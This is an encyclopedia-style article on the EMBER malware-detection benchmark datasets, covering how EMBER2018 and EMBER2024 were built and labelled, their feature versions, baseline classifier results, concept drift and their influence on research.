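For half of the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 without any loss of detection. EMBER can barely measure a rate that low, because it amounts to nine false alarms among the 100,000 benign test files, and a few more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) write that many uses of malware detection need false positive rates below 0.1%, and that comparing classifiers at such rates requires very large test sets. ROC AUC doesn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare malware is.

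### The second release, EMBER2018

Classifiers could already reach a ROC AUC above 0.999 on the first dataset, which left little room for later ones to show that they were better. So Endgame released a second dataset, now known as EMBER2018, and the original became known as EMBER2017. Roth presented the changes in a talk called "EMBER Improvements" on 26 October 2019 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security that Anderson had co-founded.

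EMBER2018 has a million files, of which 800,000 are for training (600,000 labelled and 200,000 unlabelled) and 200,000 are for testing. As before, half the labelled files are malicious and half are benign. According to the abstract of Roth's talk, Endgame selected files in a new way to make the test set harder for a classifier, removed the worst outliers, and reduced the number of files with near-identical features. The abstract doesn't explain how Endgame identified the hard files.

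As intended, the benchmark classifier's detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 93% to 86.8%, so it missed almost twice as much malware as before. Its ROC AUC fell to 0.996.

Endgame also changed the features. It corrected how EMBER handled functions that programs import by their number in a library instead of by name. The installer-like file in the first dataset has a blank in place of one function name, which may be an example of the problem. Endgame added a ninth group of features, 30 numbers for the location and size of the tables in a PE file, which brought the vector to 2,381 numbers. One purpose was to allow comparisons with Adobe's classifier, which uses the size of a file's debug section. The example record in the 2018 paper shows only whether a file has a debug section, although according to the paper EMBER already contained everything needed for the comparison.

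Endgame also recalculated the new features for the 2017 files so researchers could combine the two years. Roth's talk covered the "potential dangers" of doing so. A classifier trained on the 2017 files will probably do worse on those from 2018. Part of the decline may be concept drift, but part comes from the deliberate choice of harder files, and researchers can't tell from the results alone how much each contributes. Elastic repeats the warning in its notes to the dataset. It also warns that a classifier can give unpredictable results if its features come from a different version of LIEF than the one used in training. The same mismatch between parsers can also affect commercial detectors.

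Anderson and Roth intended EMBER for a wide range of research, including concept drift, classifiers whose decisions people can understand, and attacks on malware classifiers and defences against them. Some later projects added their own labels. Loi and colleagues, for instance, used EMBER2018 to sort malware by type, family and behaviour as well as to detect it.

After Elastic bought Endgame, the name EMBER came to stand for Elastic Malware Benchmark for Empowering Researchers. Elastic closed the code repository to further changes on 13 April 2026. Researchers were still using the 2018 files that year, although the malware in them was about eight years old. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) is one paper that used them.

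## Interos, CrowdStrike and the EMBER2024 dataset

Roth's last dated work at Elastic is the 2020 webinar. He then worked at Interos, and by August 2025 he was at CrowdStrike, which, like Elastic, sells endpoint security software. No source gives a date for either move, and Elastic's author page still lists him as a principal data scientist there.

Interos sells software for managing supply-chain risk to the US government and to companies. A manufacturer usually knows its own suppliers but may know little about the firms that supply them, and a bankruptcy or cyberattack at one of those firms can stop the manufacturer's production. According to the World Economic Forum, Interos combines large datasets to map these relationships, score the risk from each supplier and watch for changes. Roth was its chief data scientist and led a team that developed new features for the software, according to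 The Org's profile. The profile doesn't describe the features, and it is the only source for his work there.

The latest evidence of his role is the profile, which listed him as a principal data scientist at CrowdStrike in April 2026. CrowdStrike's author page lists one post by him, about EMBER2024. It is unclear whether he also works on the classifier in CrowdStrike's product. Roth has made no known public statement on the risks of AI beyond malware detection.

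### The team behind EMBER2024

Robert Joyce and colleagues presented EMBER2024 at KDD, a data mining conference, in Toronto in August 2025. The paper has eight authors. Joyce, Richard Zak, Elliott Zaresky-Williams and Edward Raff worked at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, and Gideon Miller and James Holt at the Laboratory for Physical Sciences in Maryland. The other two were Roth and Hyrum Anderson, who was by then at Cisco. Raff was also the first author of the MalConv paper.

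The team wanted to replace data that had become old and too easy to classify. The newest public dataset with over a million files, including benign ones, was about six years old.

In CrowdStrike's post on EMBER2024, Roth said the company's contribution was updating the code that calculates the features. He was the only author from CrowdStrike, so he probably did this work himself.

### Collecting and labelling the files

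Every day from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, the team picked files first submitted to VirusTotal that day. They fetched the antivirus verdicts within 24 hours and again at least 90 days later. If a file looked benign, they made sure VirusTotal rescanned it at least 30 days after its first submission, requesting the scan themselves if necessary.

The delay makes the benign labels more reliable than those of the first EMBER, which used the verdicts at the time of collection. A month gives antivirus companies time to start detecting new malware. EMBER2024 labels a file benign if no product detects it after the delay, and malicious if at least five unrelated products do. The products have to be unrelated because some companies license another company's engine or share its data, so their products can make the same mistake.

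The first EMBER required more than 40 detections, so the new rule includes malware that many products miss. But the team discarded files with one to four detections, which are probably the most doubtful. The labels still depend entirely on antivirus products, so malware that all of them missed even after the delay is labeled benign.

The team also removed near-duplicates, because otherwise thousands of slightly different copies of one program could dominate the results. An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 can't find them, since changing one byte changes the whole hash. The team used TLSH, which gives similar files similar hashes, and rejected any file within a distance of 30 from one they had already chosen. But they compared files only within the same week, so the test set may contain near-copies of files in the training set.

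Each of the 64 weeks contributed 50,500 files, half malicious and half benign. The first 52 weeks form the training set and the last 12 the test set. A separate "challenge set" of hard-to-detect malware brings the total to 3,238,315 files in six formats.

| Format | Used for | Training | Test | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win32 | 32-bit Windows programs | 1,560,000 | 360,000 | 3,225 |
| Win64 | 64-bit Windows programs | 520,000 | 120,000 | 814 |
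| .NET | Windows programs that use Microsoft's .NET | 260,000 | 60,000 | 805 |
| APK | Android apps | 208,000 | 48,000 | 256 |
| PDF | Documents | 52,000 | 12,000 | 805 |
| ELF | Linux programs | 26,000 | 6,000 | 386 |
| **Total** | | **2,626,000** | **606,000** | **6,315** |

The figures in the last column add up to only 6,291. The missing 24 are probably Windows files, because *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) counts 4,868 Windows files in the challenge set, 24 more than this breakdown.

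Most malicious files also have a family label, which groups malware that shares code or an origin. The team derived these labels from the names antivirus products give their detections. There are 6,787 families, but the 12 largest account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets, and one of them, Berbew, for about 11%. A classifier can therefore score well overall while doing badly on thousands of small families. Other tags cover behaviour (such as ransomware), file properties, packing tools, exploited vulnerabilities and the group behind an attack.

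### Feature version 3

EMBER2018's features depended on an old version of the parser LIEF, which needed Python 3.6, a version that is no longer supported. Many EMBER users were students learning about machine learning in security, and Roth wrote that because of the old software they were instead learning "the pain of Python packaging and versioning". Upgrading LIEF was not safe because it could change the features.

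The new code uses pefile, a parser written entirely in Python. Roth expected it to keep working on future versions of Python, and thought updates to it were unlikely to change the features.

Version 3 describes a file with 2,568 numbers, up from 2,381. Some of the new numbers come from the Rich header, a block of data that records which tools built a program. Others describe the program's digital signature, including whether the signer issued their own certificate and how much time passed between building and signing the file. Another 88 numbers record the parser's errors and warnings, since many malicious files don't parse correctly. The code also searches for 76 kinds of text, while earlier versions searched for only a few, such as web addresses and file paths.

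For Android, Linux and PDF files, only the first 696 numbers are used, and the rest are zero. Those 696 cover general information, the two byte histograms and the text statistics.

As with the earlier datasets, the team could not publish the original files. They released code that researchers with VirusTotal access can use to download the files, and code for repeating the collection later. According to Hugging Face's *EMBER2024 Dataset*, they later added the raw bytes and disassembled code of 16,356,790 functions from the malicious files, but no complete programs or benign code.

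### Results on the ordinary test set

Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM classifiers with 500 trees of up to 64 leaves each. They copied these settings from the benchmark for SOREL-20M, the larger dataset from Sophos, and did not tune them, so the results are a starting point for other researchers rather than the best the data allows.

The classifier they trained on all six formats detected 94.48% of the malicious test files at a false positive rate of 1%. On the first EMBER dataset, the benchmark model had detected 98.2% at the same false positive rate. The paper gives the new classifier's ROC AUC as 0.9949 where it introduces the model, but as 0.9969 in the results table and the discussion. The second value is more likely to be right because it appears twice.

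They also reported PR AUC, which summarises precision against detection rate over all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged files that are really malicious. A common way to calculate PR AUC is to rank the files from the highest score to the lowest and note the precision at each malicious file on the way down. The average is

PR AUC ≈ (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_M) / M

where M is the number of malicious files and Pₖ is the precision when the threshold is just low enough to catch k of them. Suppose that five files rank in the order malicious, benign, benign, malicious, benign. The precision is 1 at the first malicious file and 2/4 at the second, so PR AUC is 0.75. A perfect classifier gets 1, and guessing gets roughly the share of malicious files in the test.

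On the ordinary test set, the classifier's PR AUC was 0.9971.

### The challenge set

The challenge set contains 6,315 malware files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first. At least 30 days later, enough products detected them for the team to label them malicious. Such files are rare, so the team collected them throughout the 64 weeks and kept them out of the training and test sets.

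To test the classifier, Joyce and colleagues combined these files with the 303,000 benign files from the test set. PR AUC fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. ROC AUC fell only to 0.9542, but at that level a benign file scores higher than a challenge file in 4.6% of pairs. On average, about 13,900 of the 303,000 benign files ranked above each challenge file, more than twice the number of challenge files. ROC AUC doesn't reflect this imbalance because it doesn't depend on how many files there are of each kind.

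PR AUC also has a drawback, because it falls when malware becomes rarer, even if the malware is no harder to detect. Half the files in the ordinary test are malicious, compared with 2% in the challenge test, so part of the fall to 0.5722 comes from the change in proportions. Rarity can't explain all of the fall, because the same classifier scored 0.8992 in a test with the same benign files and only 2,709 malicious ones from new families. The challenge files must be much harder to detect than the malicious files from new families.

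The team also trained a separate classifier for each format:

| Classifier | PR AUC, ordinary test | PR AUC, challenge test |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 0.9971 | 0.5722 |
| Win32 | 0.9986 | 0.6646 |
| Win64 | 0.9990 | 0.4651 |
| .NET | 0.9981 | 0.8539 |
| APK | 0.9877 | 0.2374 |
| PDF | 0.9933 | 0.7841 |
| ELF | 0.9933 | 0.6008 |

The challenge scores for different formats aren't directly comparable, because about 12% of the files in the PDF test were malicious but only 1% in the Android test. The Android classifier scored 0.2374 on the Android files, which Joyce and colleagues described as particularly difficult. The classifier for all formats scored 0.7644 on the same files, so their difficulty can't be the only reason for the low score. The Android classifier had the higher ROC AUC of the two (0.9101 against 0.8700), but with only 256 malicious apps in the test, a few hundred benign apps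 near the top of the ranking would be enough to greatly reduce its precision.

The challenge scores don't measure how well a classifier would work in everyday use, because the team chose only files that existing products had all missed at first. These files are a tiny part of all malware, and most of those products already use machine learning, so the files they missed are likely to be hard for a similar classifier too. The results also don't show that LightGBM is better than commercial antivirus, because this selection guaranteed that the products would detect none of the files at first, and nobody has made a matching collection of files that LightGBM missed and the products caught.

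The set is more useful for comparing research classifiers, because they have plenty of room to improve on it. Raff and Kapoor found that only 605 of its Windows files first appeared after the training period ended, so it is mostly not a test of newer malware.

### Twelve weeks of drift

The ordinary test files reached VirusTotal between one and twelve weeks after the training period. Scores on them were high, so Joyce and colleagues concluded that the features resist concept drift over short periods. They gave a single score for the whole twelve weeks, so a gradual decline within that time would not be visible.

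They then looked at the 75 families that were absent from the training set and had at least ten files in the test set. These families account for the 2,709 files mentioned above. They concluded from the PR AUC of 0.8992 that the classifier copes well with new versions of known families but clearly does worse on new families.

The second part of that conclusion is plausible, but the comparison with 0.9971 exaggerates the difference because fewer than 1% of the files in the new-family test were malicious. If ordinary malware had been that rare, the classifier's detection rate of 94.48% at 1% false positives would have produced about 2,560 correct detections and 3,030 false alarms, a precision of 46%. A fair comparison would need a sample of 2,709 files from known families, which the paper doesn't include.

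Later work suggests that drift is easier to see over a longer period. *AsmRAG* (2026), a paper on a detector that uses a language model to compare program code, tests an EMBER classifier on files from June 2023 to December 2024. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 0.948 on the oldest quarter of the files to 0.905 on the newest. The new detector's score fell less, from 0.968 to 0.951.

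In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), Kalný, Jureček and Stamp used EMBER2024 to look for early signs of drift in six malware families. They trained small decision trees on successive periods and measured how much the trees' rules changed. Ten of the 2,568 features were enough. Two-month periods worked best, and the most reliable sign of falling accuracy was a change in which features the rules used.

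However, Kalný and colleagues dated the files by their compile timestamps, which are supposed to show when someone built the program, and dropped only about 10% of the files for having inconsistent dates. Raff and Aditya Kapoor, both at CrowdStrike by November 2026, found that 45% of the malicious Windows files and 24% of the benign ones in EMBER2024's training set had an obviously bad timestamp, such as zero, a date before 1995 or a date after the file was first seen. Some of the periods that Kalný and colleagues compared may therefore contain files from quite different times.

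EMBER2024's own split uses the date a file first reached VirusTotal. This is safer, but a file may have existed for years by then. The median gap between the compile timestamp and the first submission was 3,157 days for malicious Windows files, or more than eight years. Many of those timestamps are false, but if some are right, part of the "new" malware in the test set is old and probably resembles files in the training set. The 12-week result would then understate the drift a detector faces from truly new malware.

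Raff and Kapoor also tried to predict a file's date of first submission from the file itself. Models trained to predict the date directly had an average error of five to seven months on the ordinary test set, which is little use in a collection that covers 15 months. None of their methods could put the files in a useful order either. Researchers who want to test a classifier on files newer than its training data still need dates from a service such as VirusTotal, or a dataset that includes them.

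### The influence of EMBER

The EMBER2024 paper includes a retrospective by the people who made the earlier datasets. They counted more than 600 citations of the first EMBER, from over 350 institutions on six continents. In a sample of the citing papers, 82% of affiliations were academic and 18% industrial. Citations had passed 700 by September 2025, according to Roth's post.

They also used the language model GPT-4o to help sort citing papers by topic. About 36% were on defensive uses of machine learning, such as malware classification, and 18% were on attacks. Another 20% were surveys, and 19% presented other datasets. A citation doesn't always mean someone used the data, and the surveys in particular may only describe it.

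Teachers had emailed them to say they used EMBER in teaching from high school to graduate school. Some had evidently also asked for the benign programs, because the retrospective adds "and no, we are still legally unable to provide benign files".

Other malware datasets also use EMBER's features. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) lists SOREL-20M and ERMDS, a collection of about 106,000 samples, among those that use the second version. Because these datasets share the same features, researchers can train a classifier on one and test it on another without the original programs. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) calls EMBER "the first real public malware benchmark dataset".

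*A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection*, one of the 2026 papers that used the older files, compared ways to find files similar to a given one. When a neural network compressed the features, more than 80% of the closest matches had the same label as the given file, compared with about 40% for a traditional similarity hash.

*EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, trained every model on files from the first EMBER dataset. It split 749,986 of those files at random between training, validation and testing, although Roth had advised testing on newer files. To test separately how the models' performance changes over time, it used 125,921 files that other researchers had collected in 2022.
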